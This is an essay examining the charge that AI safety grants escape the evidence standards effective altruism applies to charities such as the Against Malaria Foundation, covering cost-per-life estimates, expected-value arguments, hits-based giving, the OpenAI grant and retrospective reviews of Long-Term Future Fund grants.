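# The charge that AI safety spending escapes the standards effective altruism sets for charities

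## The charge and the standard it appeals to

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. It took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s around a pledge to give 10 per cent of one's income to charity and a method for choosing the charity. The method came mainly from GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld. GiveWell recommends mostly global health programmes. Some EA members work to improve the lives of farm animals, and others try to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Many of the latter accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Much of their money now goes into AI safety grants, which pay for research, policy work or training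 to reduce harm from advanced AI.

Some people in effective altruism, and some who have drifted away from it, object that AI safety grants are not held to the test the movement applies to charities for the poor. Someone who believes advanced AI is dangerous can still make this objection, because it is about whether funders are consistent in what they need to know before paying a particular group to address a problem.

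### What GiveWell asks of a malaria net charity

GiveWell's *How We Work* lists four criteria for a top charity: evidence that its programme saves or improves lives, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and transparency. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bednets for mass distribution in poor countries, has met them for most of the time since 2009.

The evidence starts with randomised controlled trials, which decide by lot who receives nets and compare the two groups. GiveWell relies mainly on a review that pools 23 such trials. In *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), GiveWell takes the review's finding of a 45 per cent fall in malaria cases, adjusts it for mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide, and uses the result to calculate a cost per life saved.

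In GiveWell's example for Uganda, a delivered net costs $4.25. About 63 per cent of nets get used, 1.8 people sleep under each, and 17 per cent of those people are children under five, so it costs roughly $22 to put one more young child under a net. A grant of $1 million therefore covers about 45,000 young children for two years each. Malaria and associated causes would otherwise kill 0.64 per cent of them a year, and nets cut that rate by 51 per cent, so the grant averts about 290 deaths at about $3,400 each. GiveWell then lowers its estimate of deaths averted by about a third, because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway, which raises the cost to about $5,000 each. *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the average at $5,500 per life saved across all the net campaigns GiveWell funded in 2022–2024.

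GiveWell requires more of a charity than good evidence. It removed AMF from its list in late 2013 because it doubted that the charity could use much more money, though it still described the evidence for nets as strong, according to an update to its *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012). Scrutiny also continues after the grant. AMF pays independent survey teams to revisit a sample of households, typically nine, 18 and 27 months after a campaign, to see whether the nets are still there and in use. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2023) reports that audits matched the original survey data less closely than GiveWell expected, and that the nets seemed to be in better condition than other studies would suggest, so its researchers make only limited use of the results.

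In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives the expected benefit as 67,000 deaths averted, or about $4,100 of the grant per death. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. The plan also uses money from the Global Fund, a large international health funder, that would have bought and delivered nets without the grant. GiveWell is correcting for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. The grant also includes $9 million for about 124 surveys. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that, before the grant, researchers compared child deaths in households on either side of provincial borders where only one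 side had recently received nets. They found fewer deaths on the side with nets, and hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

These estimates involve a good deal of judgement. GiveWell does not claim to be objective and says it aims instead to make its judgement calls visible. In the 2023 estimates, its researchers assumed that malaria contributes to 0.75 further deaths for every death it causes directly, which they called a highly uncertain best guess. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the modelled benefit came from higher earnings later in life, for which they considered the evidence speculative. Even for the Congo grant, the lower end of their range (the 25th percentile) fell below GiveWell's own bar for funding. The calculation is still built around a measured effect, and a reader who doubts one of the guesses can replace it and see how the result changes.

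### What an AI safety funder asks of a research group

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Under its old name, it drew up questions for its programme officers to ask about any possible grant, in AI or elsewhere. The questions cover what need the project would fill, who is best placed to assess that need, who the funder is betting on, whether this is the right grantee, and what the right size and duration are. The list also includes cost-effectiveness as something to consider. The *Assessment Criteria* of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a more specialised funder, include how important the results would be if the project succeeded, how able the team is to carry it out, and how likely it is that someone else would soon do very similar work anyway.

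These questions follow a framework EA uses to choose between causes. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the organisation behind the 10 per cent pledge, describes it in *Effective Altruism* as a way to set priorities even where impact is hard to measure. Its criteria are a problem's scale, its neglectedness (how few resources already go to it) and its tractability (how easy it is to make progress). An applicant with a sound plan and a strong team can do well on all of these before anyone has measured an effect.

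The difference shows in how long a decision takes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It has deliberately shortened its investigations because it believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that delay can also do harm.

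Funding through GiveWell and funding for AI safety are both growing fast. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* reports that it directed $397 million to charities in 2024 and $427 million in the year to January 2026. In an announcement alongside *Looking Ahead to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools*, GiveWell said it expects its 2026 grants to exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and by autumn 2026 was on course for more than $1 billion. Other AI safety funders are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of rough estimates from 2026, puts Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, at $60 million for 2025. It puts the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes mostly small grants for reducing existential risk, at about $3 million.

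To a large extent, the same people fund both AI safety and bednets. Coefficient Giving (2026) provided $212 million of the Congo bednet grant and raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August, the same month it announced the bednet grant. These figures make it hard to argue that AI safety is taking money away from bednets, at least at this funder, but the question of standards is harder to avoid when one organisation applies two different ones.

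### The argument in premises

The critics' case can take this form:

1. Effective altruism backs a charity only on good evidence that the charity has an effect.
2. AI safety groups cannot supply such evidence.
3. No relevant difference between AI safety and other causes excuses the lack.
4. So the money that goes to AI safety is escaping effective altruism's own standard.

The first premise has to state a norm, because as a description of what EA donors do, it became false as soon as they paid for AI safety. The conclusion is only that the donors who make these grants lack the kind of reason they demand elsewhere, not that the grants do no good. These donors could respond by holding AI safety groups to the standard, or by conceding that the standard was never general.

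Critics tend to ask for "accountability" but mean different things by it, so different things would satisfy them. Some want a credible estimate of benefit before the grant, like the Uganda calculation. Some want a check on results afterwards, such as the household surveys for nets or the "lookbacks" discussed in GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29*, in which GiveWell's staff compare their predictions for a past grant with what happened. Others want the funder to answer to somebody outside it, who can demand reasons and act if the reasons are bad. GiveWell has long asked something similar of charities, and GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) includes "accountability to donors" among its requirements. GiveWell itself depends on more than 35,000 donors, who can read its reasoning and take their money elsewhere.

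A funder can meet one of these demands and fail another. GiveWell made careful estimates about nets, but its researchers admitted in 2023 that they had focused less on checking their old predictions than on making new ones, and called this a weakness. A foundation with a single donor could estimate and check carefully and still answer only to that donor.

### Was trial evidence ever the principle?

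Defenders of AI safety funding reject the first premise. They say trials were GiveWell's method for one kind of problem. MacAskill defines effective altruism as using "evidence and reason" to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and presents existential risk and farm animal welfare alongside bednets as promising causes. Jeff Kaufman's *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) defends the place of AI safety advocates in the movement, although Kaufman thought they were wrong, if not obviously so. He argued that EA is a question about how to do the most good, and that people who ask it sincerely can differ over how much progress anyone can make without good feedback loops, meaning results that show whether an action worked, soon and clearly enough to correct it. He added that most donors to AI safety would otherwise have spent the money on themselves.

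GiveWell's history supports the defenders. Its *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) said that it was running two research processes "with different criteria", and GiveWell had warned that the Open Philanthropy Project, which became Coefficient Giving, would probably not use the criteria of GiveWell's traditional work. GiveWell also never expected most good organisations to meet its top-charity criteria. *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2020) describes the qualifying charities as a relatively small portion of the sector and notes that many others do not carry out the monitoring GiveWell would want. In its latest reporting year, 71 per cent of the money GiveWell directed went outside its top charities, the first time that a majority had done so. Some of it paid for research, policy change and newer programmes with less evidence. GiveWell attributes the shift to the top charities' funding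 needs that year and says that its opinion of them has not changed.

So the premise is false if "good evidence" means randomised trials. The same examples help the defenders less against a weaker version of the premise, because in each case somebody has written down a number that later events could show to be wrong. EA donors fund campaigns to make retailers and restaurant chains give up eggs from caged hens. No trial supports these campaigns, but MacAskill can cite an Open Philanthropy estimate that each dollar spares between 38 and 250 hens a year in a cage. Coefficient Giving admits to making judgement calls about how often policy grants succeed, particularly in what it calls hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Even so, it compares its estimates with GiveWell's, and in 2022 it found that its own method made the same grants look 18 per cent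 more cost-effective. GiveWell holds the experimental grants in its All Grants Fund to a cost-effectiveness bar.

The critics can also answer by pointing to the movement's reputation. EA became known, and won many of its donors, through GiveWell's methods. Axios' *The data-driven approach* (2020) described donors who "crave cost-effectiveness" gravitating to GiveWell's annual list. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of AI risk funding by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, places early effective altruism among the movements that popularized evidence and evaluation in philanthropy. One of the first people to take the 10 per cent pledge, who later helped run a university EA group, recalls in *The sad decline of effective altruism* that the practical side of the movement came primarily from GiveWell in the mid-2010s. This writer still admires GiveWell but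 thinks the rest of the movement has let its intellectual standards fall.

The division dates back at least to 2015. After Dylan Matthews's critical article in Vox about an EA conference that year, a member who leaned towards measurable causes passed on a description of the movement as split between "quantifiers" and "speculators". The quantifiers often supported global poverty charities, though not always, and the disagreement was "fairly open and occasionally hostile". The member also alleged, more seriously, that some people in EA emphasised poverty to recruit newcomers whom they could then steer towards existential risk. The member declined to say who did this and had not attended the conference, so the allegation is better evidence of distrust within the movement than of a plan to recruit people this way.

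If the charge were true, it would show that some recruits had been misled, which is a different wrong from breaking a principle. A movement that attracts people with one method should tell them where it stops using that method. This duty matters most for small donors who give to a fund such as the LTFF because they trust EA's name. It matters little for Tuna and Moskovitz, who supply most of Coefficient's money and presumably know what they are funding.

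The critics have a stronger argument when they appeal to the defenders' own framework. Under tractability, MacAskill asks how strong the evidence behind an intervention is, and "how easy is it to tell if you're making progress". A cause can score poorly there and still come out ahead on scale and neglectedness, so a bad answer does not rule AI safety out. But the people who fund AI safety accepted an obligation to ask these questions when they adopted the framework. Nobody in the dispute expects AI safety groups to produce a trial, so the argument over the second premise has to be about whether they can offer any credible estimate at all.

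## Before the grant: can the benefit be estimated?

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, made an early and widely shared argument that the benefits of AI safety spending cannot be estimated. In the summer of 2015, he attended EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he praised GiveWell for pushing philanthropy towards evidence, but complained that a movement that began with global poverty was turning to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison, although Jeff Kaufman also gave a talk there, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015).

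Matthews suspected bias. He wrote that people who had studied computer science had persuaded one another that research in their own subject was the surest way to save the world. He objected to the reasoning that brought donors to the cause, and did not propose that AI groups undergo audits like GiveWell's.

### Two invented probabilities

That reasoning relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk, estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives of 100 years each if people travel between solar systems and learn to emulate brains in computers. Multiplying a number that large by almost any probability still gives an enormous result.

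Matthews tried two probabilities, both openly made up, for how far a gift of $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, might reduce the chance of catastrophe:

- 10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁵² = 10³⁵ lives saved
- 10⁻⁶⁵ × 10⁵² = 10⁻¹³ lives saved, or a ten-trillionth of one life

The same $1,000 spent on nets saves about 0.18 of a life at GiveWell's average cost. So the gift to MIRI is either far better than nets or close to worthless, and Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to say which.

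People at the conference told Matthews that even a very small chance of success was enough, because so many future lives were at stake. He answered with a story about a wizard who says humanity will die out unless you pay $10 for a spell. You hardly believe the wizard, but on Matthews's figures the expected saving is 10³² lives, so by this reasoning you should pay. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary reason for acting. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, reprinted the passage with approval six years later.

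### How small is too small?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), agreed that Pascal's mugging is shaky philosophy and said that the AI risk movement seldom relied on it. He attacked the smaller of the two probabilities, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined that just as a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado lifts the researcher into the air, a meteorite strikes, and a terrorist bomb goes off. The presidential election has just ended in a tie between Trump and Sanders, and the researcher has won the lottery twice running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who guesses 10⁻⁶⁶ for a charity is saying that it is less likely to help than all of these events are to happen together.

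Alexander is right about the number, and the arithmetic supports his case even more strongly than he said. With 10⁵² lives at stake, $1,000 for MIRI does more good than $1,000 for nets if it lowers the risk by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁵³. A donor can be very unsure of the true figure and still be confident that it is higher than that. But this also makes the calculation much less useful. If every believable figure is high enough, a badly run AI group passes the test as easily as a good one, so the calculation doesn't help a funder choose between applicants.

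Ryan Carey, another early critic of the article, argued that Matthews had confused deep uncertainty with deep scepticism. Matthews had doubted whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people. Carey said that someone unsure about such questions should guess nearer 50 per cent than one in a trillion trillion. He also quoted Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. Wiblin estimated that one volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, yet nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging.

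The election comparison shows that a small chance of a large effect can be a good reason to act, but it gives less support to any particular estimate for AI. Wiblin could start from vote totals and the number of campaigners, and a volunteer knows which candidate the work is meant to help. An AI safety donor has no such record. Carey's point about 50 per cent also works best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether human-level AI is possible. The effect of one grant depends on many such questions, and on how much the grant can add to everyone else's work.

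Carey answered the charge of bias by saying that critics called people worried about AI self-serving if they were computer scientists and uninformed if they were not. That is a fair reply to the claim that their motives make them wrong. But a donor deciding how far to trust a guess that no data can correct should still consider the motives of whoever made it.

Other members defended the choice of causes. They called effective altruism "a big tent" and said that working out which problems to tackle had always been half of its task, even when the answer was unexpected. They also rejected the "rounding error" remark as indefensible. Their argument defends a donor's right to consider AI, but the donor still needs some idea of what the money will do.

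Alexander's claim that the movement seldom used Pascal's mugging is doubtful, at least for the years before 2015. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had coined the term to name a puzzle, and MIRI consistently rejected arguments of this type, but many of its supporters did not. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on the idea that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. In an email conversation published by MIRI (2014), he parodied such an exchange, in which he explains that he finds the case weak and his imaginary opponent replies, "But if there's even a chance!"

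### Guesses beside measurements

Vaden Masrani made a stronger objection in 2020, one that does not depend on absurdly small numbers. He was criticising a paper in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in choosing what to do. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a donor called Shivani with $10,000 to give. They suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 per cent, and that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people are still to come. The $1 billion would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, and Shivani's share would be 100,000. Giving the $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about three, at the $3,500 per life they used.

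Masrani objected to this comparison because GiveWell's figure came from measurement, while the other came from numbers that Greaves and MacAskill had assumed. Masrani proposed that people compare subjective probabilities only with other subjective probabilities, never with ones derived from data.

Ben Chugg, who hosted a podcast with Masrani, added that nobody can settle a disagreement over invented numbers. One person might say that AI safety work cuts the risk by 5 per cent and another 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, with no data to decide between them. If people accept the lower guess, a longtermist can still reach the same conclusion by assuming more future people. Even if Shivani's donation is a hundred times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose, it still saves 1,000 lives on their figures.

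Masrani also made a more mathematical argument, that the expected number of future lives has no definite value because possible futures are infinite and have no natural order. In an endless row of alternating black and white balls, for example, half seem to be black, but the same balls can be rearranged so that two in every three are. Masrani's *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* quotes critics including Max Daniel and Elliott Thornley. Daniel pointed out that the argument would also stop anyone from estimating how many guests will come to a Christmas party. Thornley made the same point about rolling a die, since there are infinitely many things someone might shout while it is in the air. Daniel's solution was to ask about one feature of the future, such as the number of guests, and ignore the rest. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing data.

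Defenders replied that no sharp line separates measured probabilities from guessed ones. GiveWell's trials took place in particular villages in particular years, and someone has to judge how well the results carry over to a new campaign. Its estimates for bed nets also include the admittedly uncertain guess about deaths that malaria causes indirectly. Chugg accepted that the difference is one of degree but said that scepticism should grow with each added guess. Masrani's rule also doesn't help a donor with $10,000 choose between two applicants. The donor still has to choose, and the choice involves a guess even if the donor refuses to write down a number.

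In the EA Forum debate on *A case against strong longtermism*, Owen Cotton-Barratt defended longtermism but conceded that nobody should make decisions by literally calculating the expected number of future lives saved. He still thought expectations could help people reason about possible futures. If he is right, the Shivani calculation can illustrate why the future might matter, but it cannot give a funder the estimate needed before making a grant.

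A later essay with the same title, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, suggests that donors mark down a very large but speculative estimate more heavily than a modest one with good evidence behind it. This is a better way to handle the difference than banning the comparison. Suppose a donor ranks a hundred projects by estimated benefit and picks the top one. Some projects will rank high because they are good and others because somebody overestimated them, and the rougher the estimates, the more likely the top project was overestimated.

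The essay also applies Karnofsky's advice to look at a decision from several angles and let no single one dominate. Its example is a choice between malaria prevention in Nigeria and a group of legal scholars who want to draft a treaty on settling space. A single calculation might favour the scholars because so many future lives are at stake, but a donor who gave separate weight to the scholars' track record and their influence with governments might well choose malaria prevention. An AI safety group could pass this test, but it would have to show more than the size of the danger.

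### What a grant would have to achieve

The calculation can leave out future people. About 8 billion people are alive today. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life, $1 million spent on nets saves about 182 lives. A $1 million AI grant does as much good if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 182 in 8 billion, or about 1 in 44 million. Even the low end of Wiblin's range for a single campaign volunteer is more than four times as high.

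The probability is small because $1 million is a small part of a large effort. It would be small even if the whole effort had a good chance of working, so this is not a Pascal's mugging.

Suppose that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and that $10 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. The work would then cut the risk by 1 in 2,000. If every dollar contributes equally, each $1 million cuts it by 1 in 20 million and saves 400 people in expectation, about twice as many as the same money spent on nets. If the work removes only a thousandth of the risk, each $1 million saves 40 people in expectation, and nets would save more than four times as many.

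Greaves and MacAskill offered their figure as an illustration, but it can also be used to estimate the benefit to people now alive. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 per cent, then $1 million cuts it by 1 in 100 million and saves 80 of them in expectation, fewer than half as many as the same sum spent on bed nets would save. The table shows how much the estimate depends on whether future people are counted.

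| Cut in extinction risk from $1 million | Lives saved, counting 8 billion people | Lives saved, counting 10¹⁵ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 100 million |
| 1 in 44 million (equal to nets) | 182 | 23 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Greaves and MacAskill's illustration) | 80 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 100,000 |

In the middle column, a guess about the grant's effect can change the decision. In the right-hand column it hardly matters, because AI safety beats nets in every row. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* uses a larger figure, 10²⁴ future lives, so a $100 grant only has to cut the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ to match GiveWell's top charities. The essay also reports Eli Lifland's argument that if donors ignore future generations, reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the best work on present problems. The middle column fits that view,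 since AI safety may be a better or worse buy than nets for people alive today, depending on which reasonable guess one uses.

Nobody has measured a reduction of 1 in 44 million, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no series of cases in which to look for the effect. Forecasters can show that events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time, but nobody can build a similar record for odds this long. The calculation also assumes that the grant does not make matters worse, though Matthews noted in 2015 that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI.

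AI safety groups can therefore offer an estimate that need not be absurd. They can write down how likely they think catastrophe is, how much of the danger their line of work could remove and how much one more grant would add, and critics can substitute their own guesses. But unlike GiveWell's estimate for bed nets, this one isn't based on a measured effect, and a tenfold error in any one guess can reverse the result.

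### Two critics who changed their minds

Karnofsky had separated the importance of AI from the merits of a particular grant years before the Vox article. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but he did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a strong opportunity for a donor. His 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He again rejected the argument from an infinitesimal chance, and he saw no specific evidence that the organisation was suited to its task.

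Karnofsky also thought the institute's ideas might increase the danger. The institute wanted to work out how to give a powerful AI safe goals before anyone let the AI act in the world. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. He warned that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the cause. His longer account for Open Philanthropy explains that he had taken the silence of AI experts as a sign that they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he found that most had not engaged with the question. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then won support from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Karnofsky did not find its critics convincing. Progress in machine learning also made him less confident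 that developers would build tools of the kind he had in mind. In May 2016 he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority. One of the issues in his *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), published that September, was how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops when judging whether an idea is promising.

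Karnofsky had good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the cause. But he could not infer from the lack of a hidden counterargument how much a given grant would reduce the risk. He came to think that a funder could reasonably act without that estimate, which amounts to giving up the claim that GiveWell's original standard applies everywhere.

In April 2026, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. By then he was working for Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, as he acknowledges in the post. Like Karnofsky, he had read too much into silence. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less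 interested in it.

His employer gives readers a reason for caution, but much of his evidence is public. He points to two forecasters from the movement, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate and erred mostly by underestimating how much AI companies would earn. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, a year in which the actual total was heading for $650–700 billion. These are good reasons to listen to such people about how fast AI will advance, but a person can forecast AI well and still back a research group that achieves nothing.

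Matthews also describes three people he met at the 2015 conference. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews had thought that devoting a career to AI was a bad bet, and he now says that theirs succeeded beyond anything he could have imagined. But he does not say how many others at the conference made the same bet and accomplished little, and he does not return to his old worry that safety research might hasten the danger. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved into AI safety full-time in 2015. Matthews credits all three for being open to the idea that AI would matter, but he does not trace any of their achievements to a grant.

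## After the grant: can anyone tell whether it worked?

Jeff Kaufman gave a different reason to hesitate over AI at the 2015 conference that alarmed Matthews. In *Why Global Poverty?*, the text of his talk, he granted that AI risk had few researchers and little money, which counted in its favour, but he doubted that anyone could tell whether the research was working. Researchers might decide that a safe AI needs certain properties and that certain theorems would help to secure them, and then prove the theorems. Mathematicians might admire the results. But if the researchers had chosen the wrong theorems, "there's no way for us to find out", and the work would still seem to be going well.

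Kaufman thought all charity has a milder form of this problem, because one person pays and another benefits. A shopper who gets a bad product can complain or go elsewhere, while someone who gets a useless gift from a distant donor may never learn what the donor intended. Donors to the poor can make up for this by consulting the recipients, giving them cash or running experiments, but none of these methods helps when the intended benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

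Milan Griffes later extended the complaint to much of effective altruism in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Griffes objected that organisations tracked readily available measures, such as pledges signed or careers advice calls made, and criticised the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) for counting nets instead of changes in malaria. The AMF example is the weakest of these, because randomised trials have already measured what nets do to malaria, so AMF can reasonably count nets. Nobody has similarly measured how published papers or newly trained researchers affect the chance of an AI catastrophe.

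Defenders reply that this test would rule out every attempt to prevent extinction, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that was prevented. That is a good answer to anyone who demands trials, but there are weaker forms of evidence. One EA Forum commenter proposed a middle standard that policy work or technical research can meet if it also helps with something people can observe sooner, such as better forecasting or vaccines. A donor could require this and still support the cause.

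Kaufman came to a similar view. By 2023 he was working on early pandemic detection, and in the thread under Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), he argued that projects have earlier steps that do give feedback. His team could test, for example, whether they would spot a known virus in genetic sequencing data without looking for that virus specifically. CEvans replied that the donor must still guess how likely such a system is to catch the one pathogen that matters, and how much an early warning would reduce the harm.

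Feedback on the early steps has improved in AI too. In his introduction to an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, Wiblin recalls that AI safety work used to be frustrating and "low feedback". Karnofsky believes this has completely reversed. Researchers can now test their methods on capable models, which Kaufman's imaginary mathematicians could not do. But researchers still have to guess whether a method that works on those models will work on more dangerous ones.

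### What a run of failures reveals

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) gives funders a reason to carry on without visible results. He compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Their expected value is the same, so Open Philanthropy had no general preference between them, but Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like the second grant. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that many people believe set off the Green Revolution, which Wikipedia credits with saving over a billion people from starvation. On one historian's account, Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

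Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits should not require strong evidence in advance. Such evidence takes money and effort to produce, so it tends to exist only for work that other funders have already supported.

Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, each with a 5 per cent chance of a hit. The chance of getting no hits at all is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If each grant has only a 1 per cent chance, it is 82 per cent. After 20 failures, somebody who initially thought the two rates equally likely should put the probability of the lower one at about 70 per cent. The failures are therefore only weak evidence against the funder, even though at the lower rate each hit has to do five times as much good to justify the same spending.

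A longer record provides more evidence. With 100 grants, the chance of no hits is 0.6 per cent at the higher rate and 37 per cent at the lower one, so a funder that makes hundreds of grants without a hit eventually can't attribute this to bad luck. But the calculation assumes that people can recognise a hit. The Rockefeller Foundation could look at harvests to see whether its work had succeeded. Karnofsky noted that he had picked his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good, and in AI safety people often disagree about whether an effect is good.

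His examples are also all past successes. Peter Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, found the approach plausible but worried about survivorship bias, and feared that a funder with poor judgement would in effect be giving at random. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a test. One option was to check whether the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations of 1975–2000 justified everything those foundations had spent. A volunteer took the project on, but Wildeford reported in August 2017 that it was not feasible. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest typically had none from before 2000, so he could not find out how often such funders succeed.

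### The OpenAI grant

Verdicts on Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grant differ widely. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, since Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. It also set out how it would judge the result. Staff would review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years, asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk.

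This was a sensible plan for a check after the grant, but an EA Forum user who later looked for a published review could not find one. The user also saw no further grants to OpenAI and took this as a sign that the funder was disappointed, though OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and needed charity less by then.

Critics say the money helped speed up a dangerous race. One pointed out that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year was about a third of its budget. A defender who had reviewed the decision with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant and would have turned to investors sooner. A critic replied that such research depends partly on luck, and more money buys more attempts. Another participant thought the $30 million was trivial compared with the work of EA-minded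 people who took jobs at OpenAI, and guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years.

The value of the board seat is no clearer. In November 2023 the board, which included a former Open Philanthropy analyst, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Critics take his return as proof that the seat gave little influence. A defender answered that prediction markets had given Altman a substantial chance of staying out, and that if he had, the same critics would have called the seat a success. Commenters also passed on second-hand reports that the seat had led to good changes which confidentiality agreements kept secret, so outsiders cannot assess them. In Patel's interview *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), Karnofsky rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force but called the question "highly debatable".

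Safety research can raise the same difficulty. In 2026 henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, recalled that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early members of the movement, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI safer. The method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also turned language models into helpful assistants, and so into products worth racing to build. As henryaj admits, nobody knows whether others would have done the same anyway. A donor who had paid for that research could point to a clear technical success and still not know whether it had made the world safer. By contrast, everyone agrees it is bad when AMF's surveyors find a net missing.

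### Going back to look

A few people have still tried to evaluate old grants. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, followed up 23 grants that the LTFF had made at least two years earlier, leaving out five more because of possible conflicts of interest. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site, and compared what he found with what the fund could have expected.

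| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which he found disappointing, though perhaps about right for a fund that seeks hits. The first two rows add up to 48 per cent of the grants, or 74 per cent if all six in the last row also went well. Those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere at first assumed that they had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

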